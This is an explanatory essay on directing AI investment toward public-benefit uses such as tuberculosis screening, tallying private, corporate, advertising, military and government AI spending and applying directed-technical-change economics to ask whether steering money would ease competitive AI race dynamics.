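# Directing AI investment toward public-benefit uses, and whether it eases the AI race

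## The two questions: what AI is built for, and how hard its builders compete

Steering AI investment means using public money, purchasing rules, taxes or philanthropy to move artificial intelligence (AI) toward uses that commercial investors underfund, such as disease screening, basic science and services for poorer countries. Some supporters think this shift would also ease the AI race, a contest in which being first is worth so much that rivals give up safety or other aims for speed. The two effects are separate. A government could supply clinics with useful software without easing the race, or could even speed it up by buying more chips and models from the companies already competing.

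The same AI technology can be put to very different uses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains a general-purpose language model called Grok. According to SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report of June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that Grok was being used in Project Maven, the US military's AI-assisted targeting programme, which Anthropic's Claude model had initially powered. He said that Maven had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. X, Musk's social network, ranks its feed with a model whose design its engineers ported from Grok-1, PPC Land reported in January 2026. The system orders posts by how likely each user is to engage with them.

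Google has adapted language models for both medicine and entertainment. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a medical version of Gemma 3, one of Google's general-purpose models. Developers can tune the medical version further for tasks such as reporting on chest X-rays. Google has adapted another pretrained language model to recommend videos on YouTube, according to *GenRec* (2026), a Netflix paper that describes similar systems at Spotify and the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

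Chest X-rays matter most for tuberculosis, which killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. Over 60% of people with the disease report no cough, as *Bridging the analog divide* notes, so an X-ray can catch cases that a question about symptoms would miss, provided someone can read it. Sands (2026) reports in *A New Front Line* that software now reads these X-rays in over 22 countries, including in some places with no radiologist. General-purpose models can learn the task, but clinics mostly use specialised software that is narrower than Grok or Gemma. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested specialised programs in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* and found that several reached the minimum target accuracy among people with a cough, though results varied by country and patient group.

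These AI systems differ more in who pays for them than in how they are engineered. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, put over $193 million into AI-enabled tuberculosis screening between 2021 and 2025, according to its *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025). The Pentagon pays for Maven. Advertisers pay for most social feeds, and the engineers who run those feeds measure success accordingly. When Snapchat began choosing short videos with a pretrained language model, *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reported a 0.37% rise in viewing time as its main result.

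### Public-benefit, military and engagement-driven uses

A public-benefit use of AI, such as disease research, public services or tools for poor countries, is one whose value goes largely to people who do not pay for it. A military use serves armed forces in targeting, intelligence, logistics or weapons. An engagement-driven use earns money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. Much commercial AI fits none of these descriptions. For example, a bank that rents a coding assistant for its programmers both pays for the product and benefits from it.

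These definitions sort uses by who gains and who pays, and one product can meet two of them at once. A drone that searches a flooded town for survivors needs mostly the same cameras, navigation and image recognition as a drone that searches a treeline for soldiers. Such technology is dual-use, meaning it suits both civilian and military purposes, and a government that funds the rescue drone has also paid for much of the military one. A free chatbot funded by advertising helps people who pay nothing, which makes it a public-benefit use by the definition above, but the advertising also gives its operator a reason to prolong conversations that have stopped being useful.

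Data centres are even harder to classify, because they can serve every kind of use. The sworn statement about Grok comes from an environmental lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its sites. The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off power to the commercial site would threaten AI work that "supports the Department of War's military operations". Policymakers who subsidise "civilian" computing therefore cannot assume it will stay civilian.

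### Why private return and public value differ

Companies choose projects largely by private return, the profit they can keep. Social return is the total gain to everyone, minus the harm. The two differ partly because of knowledge spillovers, which occur when other people copy an invention, learn from it and build on it without paying the inventor. For example, Google released MedGemma openly, so a hospital or a rival firm can start from Google's work. Poverty widens the gap between private and social return, since a diagnosis may be worth a great deal to a patient who can pay almost nothing for it.

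Harm to outsiders has the opposite effect, making some projects look better to a company than they are for society. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that scores defendants before trial. Its biases are more likely to hurt defendants than the agencies that buy it, so the seller has little commercial reason to remove them.

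The best-known estimate of how much of an invention's value its inventor keeps comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He models an invention that cuts the cost of making something from C₀ to C₁. The inventor charges P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁), keeping a fraction α of the saving, and customers receive the rest as a lower price. Imitation and expiring patents then erode the inventor's share at a rate λ per year, so that αe^(−λθ) remains after θ years. Nordhaus estimated α at about 7% from US business data for 1948 to 2001 and took λ to be 20% based on evidence from patent renewals. The inventor therefore keeps 7 cents of each dollar saved at first, about 2.6 cents after five years and less than 1 cent after ten. Nordhaus concluded that innovators capture 2.2% of the social return over the long run, and his estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.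 Later writers often round this to 3%.

The figure counts only profit above a normal, risk-adjusted return, so a company that recovers its research costs and earns an ordinary margin adds nothing to it. It is also an average across the economy, so it cannot show that money goes to the wrong uses. If inventors kept 2% of the value of every project, they might invest too little overall, but they would still rank the projects in the right order. The order goes wrong when the share varies between projects. Nordhaus observes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new products while their patents last, whereas farming has had fast productivity growth without matching profits. The case for steering AI money rests on that kind of difference, because an application ranks lower commercially when more of its value goes to people who pay nothing for it.

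In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated what users gain from AI itself. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar tools for a month in return for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 a month per user. Across 115 million adult users, that amounts to a consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay, of about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. A later survey by the same team put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The last increase came from growth in the number of users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

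The survey's questions were hypothetical. Nobody had to give up a chatbot, and people often misjudge what they would do when asked such questions about money. The average also obscures a skewed distribution: half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% turned down $500. The $500 cap lowers the total, and the estimate leaves out harms such as compulsive use or the loss of skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with about $14 billion of worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025, but that figure excludes business customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue from all customers at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic by early 2026. The surplus still far exceeds the two combined.

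This evidence supports both sides of the argument about steering. It supports the claim that developers capture a small part of the value they create. It also suggests that commercial chatbots, most of them free or nearly free, already benefit their users greatly without any government directing the money. But the survey covered adults in a rich country who already used the tools, so it does not show what a tuberculosis patient in a district without a radiologist would gain from software that no company has found profitable to supply. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* addresses this kind of gap, arguing that a purely commercial system will favour a narrow set of profitable applications and naming the detection of illegal mining among the neglected ones.

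### What an AI race is

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, define a technological race as a competition in which the first company to develop a technology gets the largest reward. If one company cuts its spending on safety testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the order they started in, with more dangerous products. Askell and her co-authors call this a race to the bottom on safety. They treat it as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them held back, but each expects to do better by not holding back itself.

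Competition alone does not produce this result. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation and liability keep them from skipping trials. The reward for being first may also be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it. Companies may also compete indefinitely just to stay ahead, with no final prize to win, and the pressure to neglect safety is then greatest when they are close together.

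The word "race" covers at least three contests in AI, with different prizes. Companies compete for customers, investors, scarce researchers and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Competition is most intense among frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models. States compete for economic strength and for influence over other countries. A national government can set rules for the companies on its territory, but no higher authority can enforce a bargain between states.

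Armed forces compete for advantage in war, where secrecy makes it hard for either side to see whether the other has slowed down. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran with help from Maven, an AI system. Former officials told him that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, the speed that armed forces are competing for may be worth less than they believe.

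Grok is a commercial product, a military tool and the model for a social feed, which suggests that the contests overlap. But a remedy for one contest can leave another unchanged or make it worse. An agreement among American companies to spend longer on testing would ease the pressure between them, but it might alarm officials in Washington who fear that Chinese developers will use the time to catch up.

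### From moving money to slowing a race

The argument that steering investment would ease the AI race assumes that policy moves money, that the money changes what developers build, and that this change alters rivals' incentives. Each step can fail. Companies may take a subsidy for work they would have done anyway, so public money replaces private money instead of adding to it. Developers may relabel existing projects to qualify for the funds, or be unable to hire the engineers for new ones. Rivals may build many more useful things while the reward for reaching the frontier first stays just as large.

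Tuberculosis screening shows that funding can expand public-benefit uses of AI with no sign of easing the AI race. The Global Fund's money helped put AI into clinics in more than 20 countries. But that funding was tiny compared with the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI companies in 2025 alone, by Stanford HAI's count, and it gave the developers of frontier models no evident reason to slow down.

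Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust between them, large gains from mutual restraint, small losses if a rival cheats, small gains from cheating, and heavy losses for everyone if all of them cheat. A policy that steers AI investment eases the race only if it strengthens at least one of these conditions. Paying a frontier developer to write hospital software may strengthen none of them. Mozilla's case for neglected uses does not depend on whether steering eases the race.

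People who expect steering to ease the race argue that widely shared gains shrink the extra reward for finishing first and give rivals more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Sceptics reply that the same chips and general-purpose models serve every use, so public money will either leave the race unchanged or intensify it. They add that a country which diverts its best developers may lose the lead to a less careful rival. Others hold that winning is itself the public benefit, because the leader's citizens will enjoy the growth, cheaper services and security. On this view, a policy that slowed the leading country would do harm even if it worked as intended. A trace of this view appears in the title of the US Senate hearing for which Rinehart (2026) prepared his testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. The hearing's title grouped "Innovation, Affordability, and American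 Dominance" together.

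## Where AI money goes now

No single account covers all spending on AI. Investors disclose much of the funding they give to AI companies, the largest technology companies publish what they spend on data centres, and governments release some of their contracts and grants. These records count different things over different years. Most of the figures here come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which uses government procurement records and a database of deals kept by the data company Quid. The figures for data-centre plans come from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

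| Kind of money | Amount | Period | What the figure counts | What it misses or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment, worldwide | $581.7 billion | 2025 | Takeovers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings involving AI companies | AI that companies pay for out of their own income |
| Private funding (part of the row above) | $344.7 billion, of which $285.9 billion in the US | 2025 | Venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013 | Government-backed funds, above all in China |
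| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 (company guidance) | Planned spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips | Includes some assets unrelated to AI; leaves out most salaries |
| US federal AI grants | $5.05 billion | 2024 | Research and other grants with an identifiable AI component | Grants that use AI without mentioning it |
| US federal AI contracts and similar agreements | $0.81 billion | 2024 | Purchases with an identifiable AI component | Classified work and AI inside larger weapons programmes |
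| European public AI contracts | $3.7 billion | 2013–2024 | Value of contracts at award, often a ceiling | Grants, and what governments went on to spend |
| Chinese government guidance funds | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | Estimated state-backed investment in AI companies | Later years, and other kinds of state support |

Adding up the table would count some money twice. An investor who puts $1 billion into OpenAI adds $1 billion to private funding. OpenAI spends much of its money renting computing power, about $16 billion in 2025 by Stanford HAI's figures. Cloud companies build data centres to meet the demand, and that spending is counted again as capital expenditure. The overlap will probably grow, since OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion computing contract with the cloud company Oracle begins in 2027.

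### Private funding for AI companies

Corporate AI investment more than doubled in 2025, to $581.7 billion. About $214 billion of that went to mergers and acquisitions, which mostly pay a company's previous owners and don't directly fund new work. Private funding, which also more than doubled from $151.5 billion in 2024, is a better guide to new work because most of it goes to the companies themselves.

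American companies received 83% of this money. Those in California alone took in $218 billion, several times as much as all other countries combined. China came second with $12.4 billion and Britain third with $5.9 billion. India received $4.1 billion, and no African or Latin American country was among the 15 largest recipients. Where the money is invested doesn't determine who benefits, since a company in California can build tools for clinics in Kenya. But the people who choose what to fund mostly live far from the places with the fewest doctors and teachers, and they see more of what rich customers will buy.

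Stanford HAI also breaks the money down into 25 areas of business. The largest, which combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, attracted $143.2 billion. Data management and processing came next with $31.6 billion. Medical and healthcare companies raised $11.8 billion, drug companies $10.6 billion and biotechnology companies $4.8 billion. Defence companies raised $5.3 billion, marketing and digital advertising companies $2.5 billion, and education companies $1.4 billion.

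These areas add up to about $309 billion, which leaves roughly $36 billion of private funding without a listed area. The top category holds 46% of the funding with a listed area, or 42% of all private funding. A bigger problem is that the category is so broad that it can include companies that train frontier models, build data centres or audit AI systems for safety, so nobody can use it to work out how much investors spend on making AI safer. Stanford HAI itself warns readers to treat the category as a sign of growing investment in the foundations of AI, not as a measure of any one of those activities.

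The split between areas also depends on a few very large deals. Quid recorded 5,505 funding events in 2025, and only 28 exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was almost four times as large as all the funding for drug companies. The database probably counts that round under infrastructure and models. Without it, the category's share would fall from 46% of the $309 billion total to 38% of the remainder. One investor's decision about one company can therefore change the split by more than education or defence receives in a year.

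Even so, one deal is too small to explain the pattern. Investors put several times as much into the general-purpose foundations of AI as into all health-related companies together. These foundations can later serve hospitals, armies or advertisers, so most of the money is not yet tied to any particular use. Trying to steer AI by funding particular applications therefore addresses only the smaller part of the investment.

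### Data centres and chips

The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally plan to spend more on long-lived assets in 2026 than investors worldwide put into AI companies in 2025. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Meta gave its range with its third-quarter results, as reported in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). According to S&amp;P Global (2026), Alphabet raised its forecast in July from $180–190 billion to the current range.

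In January 2026 the four companies' plans came to about $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. By July they had reached $720–745 billion. The total has since fallen slightly because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its figure may not cover the same twelve months as the others. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and have told investors to expect more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year unless companies deliberately slow down.

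Only part of this is spending on AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion on Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. Amazon also builds warehouses and runs a delivery network, and its cloud data centres store files and run company websites as well as AI. At Alphabet, the "vast majority" of third-quarter capital spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that infrastructure money bought servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

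Those assets are shared among several uses. S&P Global attributes Alphabet's expansion to combined demand from Google Search, the Gemini chatbot and Google Cloud, and Alphabet does not publish the split among them. To find out how much of the $200 billion served the public, a government would have to ask the companies what the chips were doing hour by hour, and they have no general duty to answer.

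Capital expenditure also leaves out most of the cost of employing the people who design AI systems. Meta spent $39.4 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, up 57% from a year earlier (Meta, 2026). That sum covers virtual-reality headsets and other products as well as AI, but it is still more than all the world's medical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology AI companies raised in private funding in 2025.

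Much of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. The commitments cover computing capacity, inventory, leases and energy, and some extend past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A new tax or subsidy could change what Alphabet runs on its machines fairly quickly, but changing how many machines it buys over the next few years would be much harder.

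Three of the four companies have also begun to spend more than their operations bring in. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. For the four companies together, it fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% below the year before, and in the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital expenditure equalled 121% of its operating cash flow that quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first six months of the year.

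This makes outside money more important than it was when these companies could pay for everything from profits. Lenders and new shareholders want a return, which gives managers less room to spend on uses that earn nothing. The need for outside money also gives investors a say they did not have before. For example, a pension fund that dislikes a company's priorities has more influence when the company needs to sell it bonds.

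### Advertising pays for AI that start-up data do not show

Start-up funding understates how much advertising matters to AI. Marketing and digital advertising companies raised $2.5 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the total, but Quid's figures for private funding cover only money from outside investors. The companies that use AI most heavily to hold people's attention pay for it from their sales instead.

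Meta is the clearest case. According to Xinhua, advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98%. The share was the same in the first half of the year, when Meta earned $114.4 billion from advertising. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, more than the $27.2 billion that medical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology AI companies raised in all of 2025.

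Advertising still brings in most of Alphabet's revenue, but its share fell between the second and third quarters. In the second quarter, Google's advertising brought in $81.6 billion of Alphabet's $119.8 billion revenue, or 68% (PPC Land, 2026). In the third quarter, Search earned $63.4 billion of the $127.6 billion total (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) and YouTube advertising earned $11.2 billion (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026), which together made up 58% of revenue. If advertising on partner websites brought in $7.3 billion, as it did in the second quarter, the share would be roughly 64%.

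Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell because cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion, as businesses rented more computing for AI. Advertising revenue is still growing. If this shift continues, businesses that rent AI will pay for a larger share of Alphabet's data centres, and advertisers will pay for a smaller share.

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube earn more when people stay longer, because they can show more advertisements. Google Search can earn money without holding attention, since someone looking for a plumber may click on an advertisement and leave within a minute. Meta and YouTube are therefore the clearest cases of engagement-driven AI by the definition used here, and counting all of Google Search would exaggerate its extent.

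AI also helps these businesses earn money. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI was "accelerating our core business today". In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. Better ranking and targeting can cause both increases, but so can user growth or a stronger economy, and the published results do not separate these causes. Google's Sundar Pichai said in his *Q2 2026 earnings call* remarks that people were adopting AI Overviews and AI Mode, which place AI-written answers inside Search. Search revenue grew 17% that quarter.

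These features also make search engines and chatbots harder to tell apart. Google's separate Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Google can use income from Search to support the app while it decides how to charge for it. OpenAI, which has no older advertising business to rely on, began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Funding data won't show this change either, because investment in OpenAI counts as money for models whether the company later earns its revenue from subscriptions, business customers or advertisers.

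Meta's plans show how hard it is to measure spending on engagement-driven AI. If all $140 billion of its 2026 capital expenditure served its social feeds, engagement-driven uses would make up about 19% of the four companies' total, before counting YouTube. But Meta also released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, in the third quarter (Meta, 2026), and the same data centres may both train that model and rank Instagram videos. Only Meta knows how much of the money goes to holding users' attention, which could be anywhere from a small part to nearly all of it.

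That business can also have large costs. Meta's third-quarter expenses included $9.9 billion for an agreement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. That charge is larger than the total the US federal government is known to have awarded for AI in 2024.

### What the US government pays for

The federal government awarded about $5.9 billion for AI in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Of that, $5.05 billion was in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts, and $0.12 billion in Other Transaction Agreements, which let agencies avoid many of the usual purchasing rules.

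Grants and contracts go to different kinds of work. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided 42% of the grant money, or about $2.1 billion. The National Science Foundation provided 38%, or about $1.9 billion, and the Department of Energy came third with 6%. The Defense Department provided only 2% of the grant money but 74% of the contracts and similar agreements, worth about $600 million. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed with 7% and 5% of the contracts and similar agreements.

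On these numbers, defence would account for about 12% of all federal AI awards, and the US government appears to fund mostly civilian science. Medical research and basic science fit the definition of public-benefit use well. The grants are also small and widely spread. The median award between 2013 and 2024 was $304,000, which may pay for a researcher or two but would cover little of the cost of training a frontier model.

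Federal AI awards grew by about 20% in 2024, while private funding for American AI companies grew by 160% in 2025. Stanford HAI compares the $20.4 billion that the government awarded over twelve years with the $285.9 billion that American AI companies raised in 2025 alone. Federal awards in 2024 equalled about 5% of that year's private funding in the United States and about 2% of private funding in 2025.

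### Why the count misses most military AI

Government AI spending appears mainly civilian, but that depends on what the procurement records contain. Researchers at Stanford HAI took their contract data from a federal procurement database and counted spending on an award only from the point where AI-related activity first appeared in it, so that years of earlier work on the same contract weren't counted as AI spending. Their count leaves out any AI that officials haven't described in a public record.

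Federal rules let agencies keep a contract out of the database if publishing it would compromise national security. Classified intelligence and targeting systems are among the most likely military uses of AI, so the missing contracts probably involve more AI than the published ones, though nobody outside the government can tell how much more.

Some AI spending is also hidden in larger purchases. When the Air Force buys an aircraft that can fly itself, the contract may describe an aircraft, with the software as one of thousands of components. The price of an uncrewed ship covers steel and engines as well as the software that steers it. Counting only awards that mention AI leaves out such purchases, but counting their full price would overstate AI spending just as badly. Armed forces also employ their own programmers and pay for AI through ordinary software subscriptions, neither of which requires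 a separate AI contract.

For fiscal 2027, the US administration requested roughly $50 billion for military autonomy and drones through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. That is more than 80 times the value of the Defense Department's counted AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024. Congress decides how much to provide, and much of the money would buy airframes, motors, batteries and explosives. But if even a tenth of the request paid for software and the computing to run it, the government would spend about as much on military AI as on all its AI research grants.

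Private investors seem to expect something of this kind. Defence companies in Quid's database raised $5.3 billion in 2025, almost nine times the roughly $600 million in Defense Department AI contracts and similar agreements counted for the previous year. Some of that money went to companies outside the United States, and some investors may be wrong about future demand. Still, few would invest that much if they believed the whole American market was worth $600 million a year.

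Military AI could be a small part of government AI spending or the largest part, depending on what is counted. A government could therefore announce a large increase in civilian AI grants while its military spending on AI grew faster without the public seeing it.

### Europe and China

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including about $1.25 billion in 2024. Britain awarded $1.6 billion over the whole period, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. Government bodies and public authorities accounted for 63% of the contract spending in 2024, and health and education for about 14% each. Stanford HAI's breakdown does not list defence separately, so the military share is even harder to see than in the United States.

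These figures are hard to compare with American ones. European authorities often sign framework agreements, which set the terms and a maximum budget for later purchases. The records show that maximum, but an authority may spend far less. The European count also leaves out grants, because governments do not publish them consistently. Grants make up 86% of the American total for 2024, so a European count that included them might be much higher.

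China relies more on investment than on grants or contracts, judging by the figures available to outsiders. The state sets up government guidance funds to earn a profit while advancing its priorities. These funds put an estimated $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Quid counted $131.8 billion in private funding for Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025. The state may therefore have put more into these companies than private investors did, although the two periods differ.

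That changes the usual comparison between the two countries, in which American companies raised 23 times as much private money as Chinese companies in 2025. The guidance funds would add less than $8 billion a year if spread evenly over 24 years, leaving most of the gap in place, but the money probably arrived unevenly because AI was a much smaller industry in 2000. In March 2025, China also announced a new $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. By 2025 it had 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial state ownership, as many as North America, Europe and Central Asia combined, though the machines vary greatly in size.

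The guidance funds are hard to assign to any one of the uses defined earlier because the companies they back may serve different groups. A surveillance camera maker may serve the police, a chip designer may serve everyone, and a hospital software company may serve patients. An investment is not a public-benefit use just because the money is publicly owned.

### How much goes to public-benefit uses

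No government or research group publishes the share of AI money that goes to public-benefit uses, but the figures above allow a rough estimate of the range. The low end counts only civilian public money. US federal grants outside the Defense Department come to about $4.9 billion, civilian federal contracts to $0.2 billion, and European contracts for 2024 to $1.25 billion. The total, about $6.4 billion, is just under 2% of the roughly $352 billion in private funding and counted public awards combined.

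The upper end of the range also counts all private funding for medical, pharmaceutical, biotechnology, education and energy-management companies, which raised $33.3 billion in 2025. This brings the share to about 11%, which is almost certainly too high because these companies mostly sell to customers who can pay. For example, a program that helps a hospital send its bills sooner counts as medical AI, but the hospital gets most of the benefit. If most of the companies sold products like that, the share would be nearer the bottom of the range.

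Adding the four technology companies' planned capital expenditure to the total lowers the range to between 0.6% and 4%. This calculation mixes years and counts some money twice. It also assumes that none of the data centres serve the public, which is too strict because universities and health services rent computing from the same companies. A reasonable guess is that a low single-digit percentage of AI money is aimed mainly at public-benefit uses, but the true share could easily be half or double any estimate.

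A larger reason to doubt the calculation is that it omits Chinese state investment, most philanthropy and all classified spending. Another is that the civilian public money includes funding for office software and for basic research that may help frontier developers more than patients.

The biggest difficulty is that commercial money also benefits people who pay nothing. The yearly surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for American chatbot users is many times larger than all the public money counted here. Someone who treats every free chatbot as a public-benefit use could put the share at half or more. The low estimate measures what funders intend to pay for, not how much good the money does. A few billion dollars for neglected diseases could still matter more to the people who have them than another chatbot improvement.

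### One per cent of the technology companies' spending

One per cent of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026 is $7.2–7.4 billion. That is more than all the federal AI awards that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, which came to about $5.9 billion. At their planned pace, the four companies spend $5.9 billion in about three days.

The comparison depends on the year. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. One per cent of that is about $2.5 billion, less than half the federal awards of the same year. The comparison holds for 2026 because the companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years. Federal awards would have had to reach about $17 billion to grow at the same rate.

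Moving 1% of the companies' spending to public-benefit uses would therefore more than double the federal money on record for 2024, but it would not double the results, because capital expenditure buys chips and buildings, while a research grant mostly pays for people. A hospital that receives free computing still needs patient records it can lawfully use, staff to check the software and doctors willing to rely on it. Some projects are held back mainly by a lack of computing. But a district clinic with no radiologist, no X-ray machine and an unreliable power supply would gain little from $7 billion worth of distant data centres unless someone also paid for the equipment.

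## How far money can change the direction of a technology

A grant for hospital AI does more good if it still affects what inventors work on after the money runs out. Economists study such effects as part of directed technical change, the theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention get made. Most of the evidence comes from energy, cars, drugs and government laboratories, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI.

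### How profit steers invention

The theory starts with an inventor who can work on either of two technologies and picks the one with the higher expected profit. That profit depends on how many buyers there are and what they will pay. It also depends on past work, because inventors improve on what already exists. A 10% improvement to a good product is worth more than a 10% improvement to a crude one, so a technology that is ahead tends to attract the next inventor.

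Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, turned this idea into a model with two sectors. A "clean" sector supplies something like renewable energy, a "dirty" sector supplies something like fossil fuel, and the economy combines the two. In each period every scientist chooses a sector. Those who succeed make a machine better by a fixed proportion and earn the profits from it for one period. The profit a scientist can expect from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

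Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

Here η is the chance of success, p the price of what the sector produces, L the number of workers who use its machines, and A the level its technology has already reached. The constant α is the share of income spent on machines, about one-third. The price term favours the backward sector, whose output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The other two terms usually favour the advanced sector, which has more customers for new machines and better existing machines to build on.

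The direction of research depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between two products when their relative prices change. If ε is above 1, the products are substitutes and research flows to the more advanced technology, while if ε is below 1, buyers need both and research flows to the one that lags. Acemoglu and his co-authors think clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, since a factory can run equally well on electricity from either.

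Prices and employment depend on technology, so when scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the ratio reduces to roughly (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)). Suppose ε is 3, one of the values used in the paper, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. Clean research then pays a little under 40% as much as dirty research, and a government would have to add about 160% to clean profits to attract scientists. Once clean technology reaches 90% of the dirty level, a subsidy of just under 20% is enough. Soon after it catches up with dirty technology, scientists choose clean research without a subsidy.

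In this way, a temporary push can have a permanent effect, though it may have to last a long time. The paper's example assumes that technology improves by 2% a year. At that rate, a sector that starts half as advanced as its rival needs about 35 years to catch up, even if the rival does not improve.

### Why the model combines a tax with a subsidy

Redirecting research doesn't always end the harm. In the model, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1/(1−α) and the environment can survive the transition. When α is one-third, that threshold is 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, all research can move to the clean sector while dirty production keeps growing, because a richer economy buys more of everything, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, a temporary subsidy has no effect on where scientists work in the long run.

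The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy, because each corrects a different failure. The tax makes today's polluters pay for today's damage, and the subsidy rewards scientists for knowledge that later research builds on. A government could rely on the tax alone, since a high enough tax also makes dirty research unprofitable, but the tax would have to be much higher and would cut current consumption more than necessary. In one of the paper's simulations, the tax has to start 40 times higher without the subsidy, though that is relative to a very low tax.

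Waiting also does harm, because dirty technology pulls further ahead in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when clean and dirty inputs are very close substitutes (ε of 10) and the government values the future almost as much as the present, a ten-year delay does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption. Their simulation is deliberately simple, and they did not try to estimate ε for the real economy.

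Applied to AI, the model implies that a government should fund the uses it wants and also charge for the harm done by those it does not want, for instance through a tax on digital advertising. Supporters of steering who propose only grants leave out the charge for harm, which is half of the policy.

### Evidence from drugs and cars

Profit influences invention, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because promising new science can create both the inventions and the market for them. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) addressed this problem by using changes in the US population. When a large generation reaches the age at which people develop heart disease, the market for heart drugs grows whether or not researchers have new ideas about the heart. In their January 2004 draft, they reported that a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug led to 5% more new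 non-generic drugs of that type.

Later research suggests that the response is smaller. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues defined the market as what patients, insurers and governments would spend on treating a disease while a drug is under patent, and measured innovation by counting new chemical entities. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.25, a twentieth of the earlier figure, meaning that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new drugs. The two studies define markets and drugs differently, but the gap between their estimates is too wide for either to reliably predict what a purchasing programme for AI would produce.

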